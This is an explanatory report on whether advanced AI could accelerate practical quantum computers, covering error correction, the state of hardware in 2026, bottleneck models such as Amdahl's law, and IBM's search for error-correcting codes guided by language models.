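# Could advanced AI speed up the development of practical quantum computers, and what would still take time?

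## What a practical quantum computer needs, and how far machines have come

A quantum computer stores information in quantum systems, such as single atoms or small superconducting circuits, and computes by controlling how those systems interact. For some problems, known quantum methods take far fewer steps than any known method for an ordinary computer. The best-known example is factoring large numbers, because much of today's encryption relies on its difficulty. Another is simulating molecules and materials, which interests many of the physicists who build the machines more than factoring does. The mathematician Peter Shor published the factoring method in 1994, and by 1996 he had also shown how to correct errors in quantum memory and how to compute on data while it is protected from errors. No machine can yet run his factoring method on numbers as large as those used in encryption.

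Errors keep today's quantum computers from being practical. In a December 2025 keynote, published on Quantum Frontiers as *Quantum computing in the second quantum century*, the Caltech physicist John Preskill said that present machines can perform thousands of two-qubit operations and estimated that most scientific and commercial uses need billions or trillions. A practical quantum computer is therefore an error-corrected machine that runs billions of operations or more and does a useful task that ordinary computers cannot do. Physicists already use AI on parts of the problem. Google's researchers used a neural network to decode the errors in their best-known experiment, and a Caltech group found a new error-correcting code with the help of a language model. Whether AI could bring a practical machine much sooner depends on what is holding progress back, and some of the obstacles are in physics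 and manufacturing.

### Qubits, gates and errors

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit is a physical system with two usable states, written |0⟩ and |1⟩, that can also be in a combination of the two, α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. Measuring it gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|², and leaves the qubit in the state that was measured, so α and β are lost.

A gate is a controlled operation, typically a microwave or laser pulse, that changes one qubit or makes two qubits interact. Two-qubit gates can entangle qubits, so that the information lies in the correlations between them rather than in any one qubit. A quantum algorithm is a sequence of gates in which the paths to wrong answers cancel and the paths to the right answer reinforce each other. Physicists know how to arrange this only for problems with a suitable structure (Preskill, 2026, *The Road to Quantum Advantage*).

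According to Preskill's slides, the hardware is fundamentally difficult because builders want qubits to interact strongly with one another and with the control equipment, but not at all with anything else. Any stray interaction that carries away information about a qubit acts like an unwanted measurement. A qubit can lose its energy (the typical time for this is T1) or the phase relation between its two states (T2). On Google's Willow chip, both times are below a tenth of a millisecond. The control pulses are also slightly inaccurate.

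In the best machines, a two-qubit gate fails about once in a thousand tries. If each gate works with probability 0.999, a run of 1,000 gates has a 37% chance of finishing without a fault, and a run of 10,000 gates has a chance of about 1 in 22,000. At a billion gates, a faultless run is so unlikely that repeating the attempt would not help. To make such a run feasible with better gates alone, the error rate would have to fall about a millionfold, which nobody expects any hardware to achieve.

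### How checks find errors without reading the data

An ordinary computer can protect a bit by storing three copies and using the majority value. A quantum computer cannot do the same, because an unknown quantum state cannot be copied, and measuring the qubits to find the majority would destroy the state anyway. Quantum error correction avoids both problems by measuring only whether qubits agree.

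Suppose three qubits share the state α|000⟩ + β|111⟩. An extra qubit interacts with the first and second, and measuring it shows whether those two match. Another extra qubit does the same for the second and third. If the middle qubit flips, the state becomes α|010⟩ + β|101⟩. Both checks now show a mismatch for either half of the state, so the result points to the middle qubit without revealing anything about α or β.

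This small code cannot detect the other basic kind of error, a phase flip, which changes the sign of β. Codes for real machines add a second set of checks for phase flips. The best-studied of these codes is the surface code, a grid in which data qubits alternate with check qubits and each qubit interacts only with its neighbours. This layout suits superconducting chips because each circuit on them connects only to those beside it, as *An Overview of Josephson Junctions Based QPUs* (2025) explains.

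The machine repeats all its checks in rounds, or cycles. Each round produces a pattern of results called the syndrome, and a classical program called the decoder works out which errors most probably caused it. The qubits usually don't need to be physically corrected, because software can keep track of the flips. According to *Surface codes*, the standard account by Fowler, Mariantoni and colleagues (2012), the encoded information survives as long as the decoder infers the errors correctly. When it infers wrongly, a logical error occurs, meaning that the protected qubit itself has changed.

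A code's distance d measures its strength and is the smallest number of physical errors that can corrupt the logical qubit undetected. A distance-3 code can correct any single error, and a distance-7 code can correct any three. A distance-2 code can detect an error but cannot locate it, so the user has to discard the run.

A larger code also has more parts that can fail, so enlarging it helps only if their physical error rate is below a value called the threshold. Fowler and colleagues put the threshold at 0.57% for the surface code. Simulations in *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) gave 0.7–0.8%, and Preskill uses 1% as a rule of thumb. The threshold depends on the decoder and the assumptions about noise, so it is approximate.

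Surface codes need many physical qubits because each patch of the grid holds only one logical qubit. Quantum low-density parity-check (qLDPC) codes can hold many logical qubits in one block, but their checks usually connect qubits that are far apart, which is harder to do on some hardware than on others.

### Three kinds of hardware

Superconducting qubits, which Google and IBM build, are circuits on a chip cooled to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero. According to Preskill's March 2026 figures, Google's Willow has 105 qubits and IBM's Heron has 156, and two-qubit gates on both are about 99.88% accurate. The circuits are fixed in place. Their main advantage is speed. A gate takes tens to hundreds of nanoseconds, and a full round of surface-code checks on Willow takes 1.1 microseconds.

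Neutral-atom machines use focused laser beams to hold single atoms in a vacuum. The lasers can carry one atom across the array to another, which makes the long-range checks of qLDPC codes much easier. The arrays can also be large. A Caltech group has held 6,100 atoms at once, though Quanta Magazine's *New Advances Bring the Era of Quantum Computers Closer Than Ever* notes that it did not compute with them. Harvard, MIT and the company QuEra compute with an array of 448 atoms, which has a gate accuracy of 99.54% in Preskill's list.

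Neutral-atom machines are slow because moving atoms and reading them out stretches each round to about a millisecond, and even that figure is partly an assumption. A Caltech design for a code-breaking machine assumes it can complete one round per millisecond while replacing lost atoms. Jeff Thompson, a Princeton physicist who runs a neutral-atom company, told Quanta Magazine that the group had made "aggressive assumptions" about speed. Mark Saffman of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, also chief scientist at a neutral-atom firm, wanted to see a million rounds on a small array first.

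Trapped ions are charged atoms that electric fields hold above a chip. The company Quantinuum moves them around its 98-qubit machine, Helios, so that any pair can interact. Helios has the most accurate gates in Preskill's list, at 99.92%, but it is slow for much the same reason as the atom arrays. *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Lavasani, Reed and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two slowest operations are cooling the ions' motion with lasers and moving the ions. It describes decoders that take 0.2 to 0.5 milliseconds per round of error correction as roughly ten times faster than needed to keep up, which implies that each round lasts several milliseconds.

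These differences matter for long calculations, since a billion cycles take about 18 minutes at 1.1 microseconds each but more than 11 days at one millisecond. Movable qubits recover some of the lost time because they can carry out logical gates with fewer rounds of checking. Preskill, who is affiliated with the neutral-atom company Oratomic, still called the millisecond cycle "a major disadvantage".

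### Why better qubits shrink the whole machine

Below the threshold, the logical error rate per cycle, ε, falls exponentially as the distance grows:

ε(d) ∝ (p / p_thr)^((d+1)/2)

Here p is the physical error rate and p_thr is the threshold. Raising the distance d by two multiplies the logical error by p/p_thr. The suppression factor Λ (lambda), about p_thr/p, is the factor by which the logical error falls with each such increase. A surface-code patch has d² data qubits and d² − 1 check qubits, for a total of 2d² − 1.

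This was only theory for almost three decades. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI, 2024) reported the first clear demonstration on a surface code. Using patches of distance 3, 5 and 7 on Willow, the team prepared a logical state, ran up to 250 cycles of checks, read out the data qubits and compared the corrected result with the state they had prepared. The largest patch used 49 data qubits, 48 check qubits and 4 more to remove leakage, a fault in which a circuit slips into a state that is neither 0 nor 1. Its logical error was 0.143% per cycle, and Λ was 2.14. The logical qubit lasted 291 microseconds, 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit in it.

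An error of one in 700 per cycle is still far too high. A machine with 1,000 logical qubits that runs for a billion cycles has 10¹² chances to fail, so each logical qubit needs an error rate of around one in 10¹² per cycle. Willow's rate of 1.43 × 10⁻³ is 1.43 billion times higher than that. Closing the gap takes 28 successive divisions by 2.14, and each division requires increasing the code distance d by two. That gives d = 7 + 2 × 28 = 63, at which each patch needs 2 × 63² − 1 = 7,937 physical qubits. A thousand logical qubits would need nearly eight million, not counting the extra space that computing takes.

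If the starting error stayed the same but Λ were 4, dividing it by Λ sixteen times would be enough, so the distance would be 39 and the patch would need 3,041 qubits. This still understates the benefit of better hardware, because halving every physical error would roughly double Λ and also lower the starting error, ideally by a factor of 16 at distance 7.

| Case | Λ | Target error per cycle | Distance | Physical qubits per logical qubit |
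|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willow as measured | 2.14 | 1 in 10⁶ | 27 | 1,457 |
| Willow as measured | 2.14 | 1 in 10¹² | 63 | 7,937 |
| Same starting error, larger Λ | 4 | 1 in 10¹² | 39 | 3,041 |
| All physical errors halved | 4.28 | 1 in 10¹² | 33 | 2,177 |

The first row is Google's projection, and the other rows follow from the same rule. Saving a qubit also saves the work of fabricating, wiring, cooling, tuning and decoding it. A modest improvement in the quality of the parts therefore means the machine needs millions fewer of them.

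Google's experiments partly support the rule. The researchers deliberately added errors and measured how the logical error changed. On the surface code, the exponent was about 80% of its ideal value, probably because some faults on the chip occur together. The agreement was better on a repetition code, a simpler code related to the three-qubit example that guards against only one kind of error. At distance 15, halving the rate at which checks fired cut the logical error about 250-fold, close to the predicted 256-fold.

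In the same repetition codes, the logical error rate stopped falling as fast as the rule predicts beyond distance 15, and it levelled off at a floor of around one in 10¹⁰. This was mainly because of bursts of errors that hit some thirty neighbouring qubits at once, about once an hour. The largest code, at distance 29, recorded no failures, but the team thought it had probably been lucky in decoding the few worst bursts. Increasing the distance does not get past such a floor, so the 7,937-qubit patch would reach its target only after someone had found and removed the source of the bursts, which the team did not know. Earlier chips had a similar problem, with a different kind of burst every ten seconds or so and a floor near one in a million, and a change in the design of the superconducting junctions largely fixed it.

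Estimates of Λ based on gate errors alone can also be too optimistic. Preskill's 1% threshold and Willow's gate errors of about 0.12% would suggest a value near 8, but Google measured 2.14. The measured value is lower because each cycle has other sources of error: qubits sit idle while others are read out, measurements go wrong, qubits leak out of the two states used for computing, and neighbouring qubits disturb each other. Gate errors were still the largest item in Google's error budget.

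### Where the hardware stands in late 2026

In February 2025, Preskill wrote in *Beyond NISQ* that he hoped Willow would be followed by larger values of Λ, larger codes with much lower error rates, and eventually logical gates far more accurate than physical ones. Trapped-ion machines have since achieved much of this.

In September 2026 Quantinuum's *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026) gave an error rate of about 5 in 100,000 per logical qubit per round on Helios. A month later Lavasani and colleagues, also at Quantinuum, reported a rate about ten times lower. The company's press release, which Thailand Business News reposted as *Quantinuum Breaks Error-Correction World Record by 10x*, described this as "just five errors in a million operations". The team measured memory, though "operations" could suggest gates. They encoded one logical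 qubit in a distance-7 colour code (a relative of the surface code that makes some logical gates easier) using 73 physical qubits, ran 20 rounds of checks, and read out the result. They repeated this 29,000 times, for a total of 580,000 rounds, and saw 3 failures. The error rate was therefore about 5 in a million per round, with a statistical range of roughly 3 to 9 in a million. The suppression factor across distances 3, 5 and 7 was 12.

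Logical two-qubit gates at distance 5 failed 7 times in 100,000. The same operations on bare physical qubits failed about 95 times in 100,000, so encoding reduced the error rate by a factor of about 13. A distance-7 gate test needs two large patches and does not fit on Helios.

Much of the improvement came from reducing one physical fault, leakage. Barium ions, like superconducting circuits, leak out of their two working states, and one leaked ion can set off a cascade of further errors. The team added laser pulses that push most leaked ions back, and ran them during the cooling so that they added no time. Compared with the older method of regularly swapping ions out, this cut the logical error fourfold at distance 3 and eightfold at distance 5, a pattern consistent with the scaling rule.

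If Λ stayed at 12, a colour-code patch would reach one error in 10¹² per round at distance 21, with about 660 physical qubits, a twelfth of the Willow figure. Three failures are weak evidence for an extrapolation over six orders of magnitude, and nobody has looked for an error floor on Helios at error rates that low. Each round on Helios also takes thousands of times longer than one on Willow. Still, the comparison shows how much the size of a future machine depends on qubit quality.

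The October experiment used Clifford gates, which an ordinary computer can simulate efficiently. A general-purpose quantum computer also needs at least one other kind of gate, usually produced by preparing a special "magic state" and using it up. By some estimates, older ways of preparing these states would take up as much as 95% of a machine's capacity. *Bringing the magic* (Rosenfeld and Gidney, 2026) announced in October that Google had made one of the less demanding methods, magic state cultivation, work on its hardware. The method tests each state for errors and discards the bad ones. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported about 40 times fewer errors and states that are 99.99% accurate (*谷歌量子计算取得新突破，Willow芯片错误率降低约40倍*, 2026). Google has yet to show that the technique works in much larger systems.

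Lavasani and colleagues said their demonstration lacked magic states and real-time decoding; they had analysed their data afterwards. Real-time decoding matters because some gates depend on the decoded result of an earlier measurement. On 2 December 2026 Quantinuum reported a universal fault-tolerant logical computation on Helios, meaning one not confined to the easy gates, with graphics processors decoding as it ran (Ur Rehman, 2026, *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation*).

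The algorithms run so far are small. In November, Quantinuum and the bank JPMorganChase ran an optimisation method on 12 logical qubits, using 97 physical qubits and 2,132 physical two-qubit gates. The researchers did not claim fault tolerance for the computation as a whole, according to Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026). Infleqtion, Saffman's company, ran 30 logical qubits in 80 atoms, but the code had distance 2 and could only detect errors, not correct them, as Ivezic (2026) notes in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*. IBM has announced a superconducting processor designed for 10,000 operations, as Dotson (2026) reported in *IBM Quantum announces upcoming Nighthawk r3 processor designed to execute 10,000 operations*.

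The largest of these demonstrations run to thousands of operations, while useful work starts at billions. Quantinuum is aiming for a fault-tolerant machine by 2029. AI might help with several jobs along the way. Researchers can search for codes that need fewer physical qubits for each logical one, and for algorithms that need fewer logical qubits and steps. Better algorithms have already sharply reduced the estimated size of a code-breaking machine. Researchers can also write decoders that infer errors more accurately while keeping up with the hardware. Calibration, the measuring and setting of every control signal, lowers the physical error rate of an existing machine, while better materials lower it for the next one. Researchers also have to build, cool and test the machine, which takes fabrication runs, refrigerators and months of measurement as well as ideas.

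## Theory: how much a project speeds up when only the thinking gets faster

Improving a quantum processor takes thinking and physical work. Physicists design a chip, a factory makes it, a refrigerator cools it, and the physicists measure it and use the results to design the next one. An AI that thinks much faster than people would shorten the design and analysis, but the chip would take as long as before to make and cool. The overall speedup therefore depends on how much of the total time goes to thinking.

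Computer scientists have a rule for this. In 1967 Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that they can share. Applied to research, Amdahl's law is

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If a project takes one unit of time and thinking accounts for a share s of it, making the thinking k times faster cuts that part from s to s/k. The physical work still takes 1 − s, so the whole project cannot speed up by more than a factor of 1/(1 − s), however large k becomes.

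Suppose that fabrication, cooling and measurement take 60% of a hardware project's time, so that s is 0.4. The 60% figure is an assumption. Thinking ten times faster would make the project 1.56 times faster, and unlimited thinking speed would make it at most 1.67 times faster. Even with unlimited thinking speed, a ten-year project would still take six years, and most of the time saved would come from the first tenfold improvement.

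The maximum speedup rises if AI also reduces the amount of physical work. If better choices halved the number of experiments, and the physical time halved too, that time would fall from 60% of the original total to 30%. The project could then go at most 3.3 times faster, taking three years instead of ten.

| Illustrative project | Thinking speed unchanged | Thinking 10× faster | Unlimited thinking speed |
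|---|---|---|---|
| 20% thinking | 1× | 1.22× | 1.25× |
| 40% thinking | 1× | 1.56× | 1.67× |
| 40% thinking, half the experiments | 1.43× | 2.94× | 3.33× |
| 80% thinking | 1× | 3.57× | 5× |

*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies the same formula to designing ordinary computer chips. If writing candidate designs takes 20% of the time, which is again an assumption, and AI does it 20 times faster, the whole job goes only 1.235 times faster. It uses this example to warn against extrapolating from one stage to the whole job.

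*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical three-year biomedical project with 24 months of thinking and 12 months of laboratory work. Making the thinking 100 times faster cuts the total to 12.2 months, about a threefold speedup. If nine of the laboratory months also go 25 times faster, and three stay fixed for processes such as cell growth, the project takes 3.6 months. The three fixed months, 8% of the original schedule, make up 83% of the new one.

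The factors of 100 and 25 came from the best results on individual tasks, and eight senior biomedical researchers doubted that they would carry over to whole projects. Seven of the eight thought the figure for carrying out experiments was too high. All seven who gave an opinion on the figure for designing experiments thought that was too high as well. Thinking had taken 73% of the time on their own past projects. A project that has to make and cool chips could spend a much smaller share of its time on thinking, and the formula's result is very sensitive to that share.

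### Overlapping work and movable money

Amdahl's law assumes that steps happen one after another, but in real projects they partly overlap. A team can design its next chip while the current one is in the refrigerator. Speeding up the thinking done during such a wait doesn't shorten the project, so s should count only the thinking that holds up the next step.

The law also assumes a fixed goal. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted work, contrasts it with Gustafson's law, a 1988 observation that people often use extra capacity to do more in the same time. A quantum laboratory might study each chip far more thoroughly and produce a better machine on the same date.

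Money can also move between tasks. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) models research as a set of tasks that people or machines perform within a fixed budget. A parameter θ describes how strongly the weakest tasks hold back the rest. At θ = −1, the tasks combine as in Amdahl's law. Earlier estimates across hundreds of scientific and technical fields put the typical value near −1.

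About a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. If all of these became infinitely productive, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of 1/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5. Jones's model gives 2.25, because the money previously spent on them can now go to the remaining tasks. Those tasks get 1.5 times as much money, which multiplies the speed-up by 1.5 again.

If the 60% in the earlier illustration were a share of spending, the limit would rise from 1.67 to 1/0.6², or about 2.8, by the same reasoning. The higher limit applies only if extra money speeds up the physical work in proportion. For example, a second refrigerator lets a team cool two chips at once but doesn't cool either chip faster.

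In Jones's model, the range of tasks that AI can do matters more than how well it does each one. With θ = −1 and unlimited machine ability, automating a quarter of the tasks that people now do speeds up progress at most fourfold. The limit rises to tenfold when about half the tasks are automated and 225-fold when 90% are. These limits also assume that the laboratory's instruments become infinitely productive, so they are too high for work that depends on slow equipment.

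### What stays slow when intelligence is plentiful

The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that the growth of a whole economy may similarly depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Computers have become about 10¹¹ times faster since the Second World War, but economic growth has not sped up to match. Power stations have become only modestly more efficient over that time, partly because thermodynamics limits how much heat can be turned into work.

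In their chapter, if a superintelligence could also keep finding ways to improve the physical tasks, those tasks would stop holding back growth. If it could perfect only some of the essential tasks, the others would still limit output. The disagreement over how much AI can speed up physical research is largely about which case applies.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate from American history that if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, later productivity growth would have been 87% lower. Better machines on the same tasks would have achieved little, because the tasks still done by people, the "weak links", would have held back the rest. If this pattern continues, their model projects that growth will speed up, but only to 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but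 only around 2060, when the last weak links are gone. The results are preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to judge which tasks businesses had automated and when.

Charles Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. This weak link in research may not last, because choosing what to calculate is itself thinking, and AI may take it over. Chip fabrication is a more lasting weak link, because better thinking by AI will not by itself shorten the time a chip takes to make.

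In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, lists five things that would hold back an AI that was smarter than Nobel laureates and ran as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

- **The speed of the outside world.** Experiments on cells, hardware and materials take time, and many have to follow one another because each builds on the last.
- **The need for data.** Particle physicists have many theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and greater intelligence might not help much.
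- **Intrinsic complexity.** In a chaotic system, small errors grow so fast that even a huge increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly.
- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, institutions and people's reluctance to change their habits slow down work that is technically possible.
- **Physical laws.** Some limits are absolute, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit.

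The first two limits already affect quantum hardware. The error bursts that Google's team could not explain came about once an hour, so recording a hundred of them takes about four days on one chip, however fast the analysis is. Confirming that a logical qubit fails only once in 10¹² rounds takes longer, because seeing even one failure would take 13 days on average at Willow's 1.1 microseconds per round, and 32 years at the one millisecond per round assumed for neutral-atom designs.

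Amodei concludes that there is an "unavoidable constant delay", because experiments and hardware designs take time and must be repeated a certain number of times. Amodei still expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years, but doubts it could fit 100 years into one. One reason for this optimism is that important discoveries are often made long after they become possible. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

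Quantum computing has had gains of this kind too. Quantinuum improved a machine it had already built by adding laser pulses to counter leakage. Nobody knows how many more such improvements today's hardware allows, but AI could look for them without waiting for a new processor.

### The case for a century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues for much faster change. It measures AI's research effort by the number of human researchers needed to match it. On the trends of early 2025, this effort was set to grow at least 25-fold a year, while human research effort grew by about 4%. Once AI matches all human researchers, even fivefold annual growth in AI's effort would multiply total research effort about ten million times in ten years.

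The paper's model assumes that progress grows more slowly than research effort, because discoveries become harder to find and researchers duplicate one another's work. In this model, fitting a century of technological progress into a decade takes about a thousandfold increase in effort. The paper raises this to ten thousandfold to account for delays from experiments and equipment. Its cautious forecast is a ten-millionfold increase, a thousand times more than required.

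The added factor of ten is the weak point because it assumes that more thinking can make up for slow experiments. In the weak-links models, it can't, or can only up to a limit. If an essential step still takes a year, the project takes at least a year, even with ten thousand times as much thinking. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* responds that AI would find ways to shorten or avoid such steps, so the disagreement is about whether those ways exist in a given field.

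The forecast is also an average over all technology. The authors say it could hold even if medicine and particle physics made no progress, provided that mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields moved fast enough. They expect smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive. Chips, lasers and refrigerators belong in that group, so the forecast could be right about technology as a whole while quantum hardware lagged behind. Progress could be very fast on error-correcting codes, decoders and algorithms, which are mathematics and software.

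### Ways around the slow steps

AI could reduce the number of experiments by choosing them better. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that if experiments become the bottleneck, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research to planning the most useful ones. Planning helps most when there are many options to try and each result comes back quickly. Calibration is like this because each measurement can begin as soon as the last one ends. In materials research, one trial can mean growing a film, making a device from it and cooling the device. Avoiding a trial there saves more time and effort, but AI gets fewer results to learn from.

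In the illustration where physical work takes 60% of a project's time, a tenfold speed-up would require cutting that physical time to a sixth, even if the thinking took no time. Some measurements also need many repetitions. Quantinuum, for instance, saw only three failures, too few to give a precise error rate. Google used an indirect method, deliberately adding errors to make failures more frequent, but this did not reveal the error floor.

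Simulation could replace some experiments. Researchers can already test many error-correcting codes on ordinary computers before anyone builds the hardware, because the checks use only Clifford gates, and simple random errors are easy to add to the simulation. Simulating a general quantum device exactly is much harder because the state of n qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes (the equivalents of α and β for one qubit). At 16 bytes per amplitude, storing the state of 50 qubits takes about 18 petabytes, and each additional qubit doubles that. Willow's 105 qubits would need about 4 × 10³¹ amplitudes, far more than any computer could store.

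Ordinary computers can simulate some quantum devices efficiently, when the qubits are only weakly entangled or the calculation has a special structure, and AI may find more of these shortcuts. But if an ordinary computer could efficiently simulate every large quantum device, there would be little reason to build a quantum computer.

A simulation also includes only the faults its programmers put in. A model of Google's chip based on known faults would not have shown the hourly bursts. Simulation is therefore more useful for choosing between designs under known conditions than for discovering why a real chip malfunctions.

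Running experiments in parallel gets more done, though each one takes as long as before. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe an automated chemistry system that handled 16 samples at a time and completed 688 experiments in eight days. Doing them by hand, at an estimated half a day each, would have taken about 40 times as long. This helps when the experiments are independent. A thousand logical qubits running side by side would shorten the 32-year test to 12 days, but someone would have to build them first. Parallel work helps less when each experiment depends on the result of the one before. A factory can put many versions of a circuit on one wafer, the disc of silicon from which it cuts chips, but a design based on the test results has to wait for the next wafer.

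Robots can handle samples faster and shorten the gaps between steps. One robotic system made 20 chemical compounds in 72 hours, compared with 120 hours by hand. Hebenstreit and colleagues also cite a protein-engineering project that used automation with AI and took six months, including shipping delays. Its developers thought the same work could take two months with better planning, and one or two weeks if it ran continuously. Most of that possible saving was in logistics. Robots could bring similar savings in moving, mounting and wiring quantum chips. Once a chip is cold, software can run the measurements, so robots can help less.

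The last reply is that a project can choose a design that does not need the slow step. Atoms of the same isotope are identical, so a neutral-atom machine needs no factory to make its qubits and avoids the variation between manufactured circuits. It also does not need a refrigerator that reaches a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero. However, its rounds are slower, and it needs lasers that can control thousands of atoms, so changing designs can replace one bottleneck with another. This is still the most open-ended of the replies, because nobody can list every possible design. Amodei likewise expects AI to find ways around many limits that are firm in the short run.

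### Delays from physics, money and habit

How much AI can shorten a delay depends on its cause. Some delays are physical. Heat takes time to leave a metal plate, an atom takes time to move across an array, and a burst that happens once an hour can't be recorded more often than that. Faster thinking doesn't shorten these waits, though a different design may avoid them.

Money can shorten other delays. A group that waits for its turn on a shared refrigerator could buy its own, and a factory with a queue could add equipment. AI would make such purchases more worthwhile, since a laboratory with many good ideas gains more from each extra machine. But the new equipment would itself take time to build and install.

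Habits and rules cause the rest. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite findings that peer review took 17 weeks, although each reviewer spent only about six hours on a paper per round. All eight researchers they consulted thought the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools would limit the gains at least moderately, and six called it a major or crucial limit. Institutions could remove much of this waiting without new technology, but may have reasons to keep some of it, such as the need for safety checks.

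A single wait can have all three causes. Suppose a laboratory orders a chip and receives it twelve weeks later, after four weeks of approvals and shipping, six weeks in the factory's queue and two weeks of processing. An AI that finishes the design in an hour saves none of the twelve weeks. Better organisation could remove most of the time spent on approvals and shipping, and more factory capacity could remove the queue. Shortening the processing would require a different manufacturing method or a different kind of qubit.

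## Simulation studies: AI search for error-correcting codes and circuits

Designing an error-correcting code involves almost no waiting for chips to be made or cooled. A code is a mathematical rule, so researchers can calculate its properties and simulate how well it corrects errors on ordinary computers. This suits AI unusually well, because a program can propose a code, get a score within minutes and try again thousands of times.

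### Three numbers that describe a code

An n,k,d code spreads k logical qubits over n data qubits and has distance d. The distance-7 surface code on Willow is a 49,1,7 code. The number n excludes the check qubits, which often double the total.

IBM plans to build its error-corrected machines around a qLDPC code called the gross code. It encodes 12 logical qubits in 144 data qubits (a gross) at distance 12, so it can correct any five errors. Twelve surface-code patches of the same distance would need 12 × 12² = 1,728 data qubits, twelve times as many. This ratio is a quick way to compare codes, and equals kd²/n for a code with n data qubits, k logical qubits and distance d. It is 1 for the surface code and 12 for the gross code.

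The gross code belongs to the family of bivariate bicycle codes. The data qubits form two rectangular grids whose edges wrap around, and each check touches three qubits in each grid. All checks of one type use the same pattern, shifted to different positions. Choosing a code therefore means choosing a grid size and two sets of three positions. On a 15-by-12 grid there are 955,860 ways to pick three positions, which gives about 9 × 10¹¹ pairs of sets. Many of these pairs give equivalent codes, but there are also many other grid sizes and code families. The positions change in whole steps, so a search can't improve a code through small, continuous adjustments.

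Linear algebra gives k quickly. Calculating the distance, d, is much harder because it requires showing that no set of fewer than d errors can pass every check and still change the data. There are more than 10¹⁹ ways to choose 11 qubits out of 288. An approximate method can search for a small harmful error. If it finds one on 12 qubits, the distance is at most 12, but a smaller harmful error may still exist. Exact methods can rule that out, but the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

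Researchers first applied AI to this problem through reinforcement learning, in which a neural network makes a series of choices and receives a reward for good results. This method found small codes, some matched to the noise of particular hardware, and circuits for encoding data in them. *Large-Language-Model Discovery of Quantum LDPC Codes through Structured Concept Evolution* (Liu and Marquardt, 2026) notes that these methods work on codes of one fixed size and do not produce rules that extend to larger ones.

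### How IBM's search works

*Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues, June 2026) describes a search in which language models write programs that generate error-correcting codes. Each round has six steps.

1. A language model receives one of the best programs so far, its scores and some background on the algebra. It proposes an edit. The first program was about 300 lines of Python and already contained several known patterns.
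2. The edited program generates candidate codes for grids of different sizes.
3. A two-second screen calculates k on two small grids. It rejects programs whose codes hold no logical qubits there, about 30% of them.
4. The remaining programs generate codes for eight grids, most of them larger. An approximate decoder estimates the distance of up to ten candidates per grid, which takes 30 to 60 seconds.
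5. Integer programming, an exact method for problems with whole-number variables, calculates the distance of the most promising codes. This takes around ten minutes per code. If time runs out, it gives only an upper limit.
6. The program and its scores go into an archive, from which the next round draws.

OpenEvolve, the open-source software behind this loop, keeps the best program of each of several kinds, as well as the best overall. It also maintains four to six separate populations and occasionally copies programs between them. Both features help stop the search from settling on one idea too early. Oratomic used the same software in its work on a code-breaking machine.

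When a search evolves programs instead of individual codes, one good edit can produce a series of codes. For example, the edit "put one position a third of the way across the grid" applies to grids of every size.

IBM's team ran five such campaigns, with about 1,650 rounds and 200,000 candidate codes. The campaigns took about 140 hours of computing and US$400 in language-model fees, including control experiments and failed runs. The first three ran on a single desktop workstation.

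In those three campaigns, the exact calculation came only after the search had ended, and errors in the approximate decoder's estimates misled the search. For one code, the decoder estimated a distance of 24 when the true distance was 2. In one run, a language model switched to patterns that kept the two directions of the grid separate, and the program's score jumped by 40%. The model had rediscovered a known family of codes with many logical qubits. The exact calculation later showed that every code of this kind in the catalogue had a distance of only 2 or 4, so nearly useless codes had been receiving high scores.

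The team then moved the exact calculation into the loop. The next campaign, which also searched a wider range of codes, took 92 of the 140 hours. The delay now came from computing distances. Unlike the wait for a chip, this delay shrinks when a laboratory adds computers, because they can check different codes at the same time.

### What the search found

The search produced 465 distinct codes. In 97 of them, separate checks detect bit flips and phase flips, as in the gross code. The other 368 have checks that mix the two. For 117 of those 368, the team has only an upper limit on the distance or has not fully confirmed it.

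One of the codes that initially looked most promising, 288,24,12, had twice as many logical qubits as the gross code at the same distance. A later test showed that it was two unconnected copies of the gross code.

The best new distance-12 code that does not split in this way is 288,16,12. It is less efficient than the gross code, scoring 8 on kd²/n compared with 12. Two gross codes on the same 288 data qubits would hold 24 logical qubits instead of 16. The new code's main advantage is that its connections are short relative to the size of the grid. None of the new codes that do not split beats the best known score for its size.

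Another code, 288,50,8, holds 50 logical qubits, while the previous record for the family was 16. In *Can LLMs discover quantum error correction codes?*, IBM Research says the code's relatively low distance limits its usefulness. Four errors can be enough to make it fail, compared with six for the gross code. In simulations with a bit-flip rate of 3%, the new code lost data in 4.7% of trials and the gross code in 0.5%, although the new code was protecting four times as many logical qubits.

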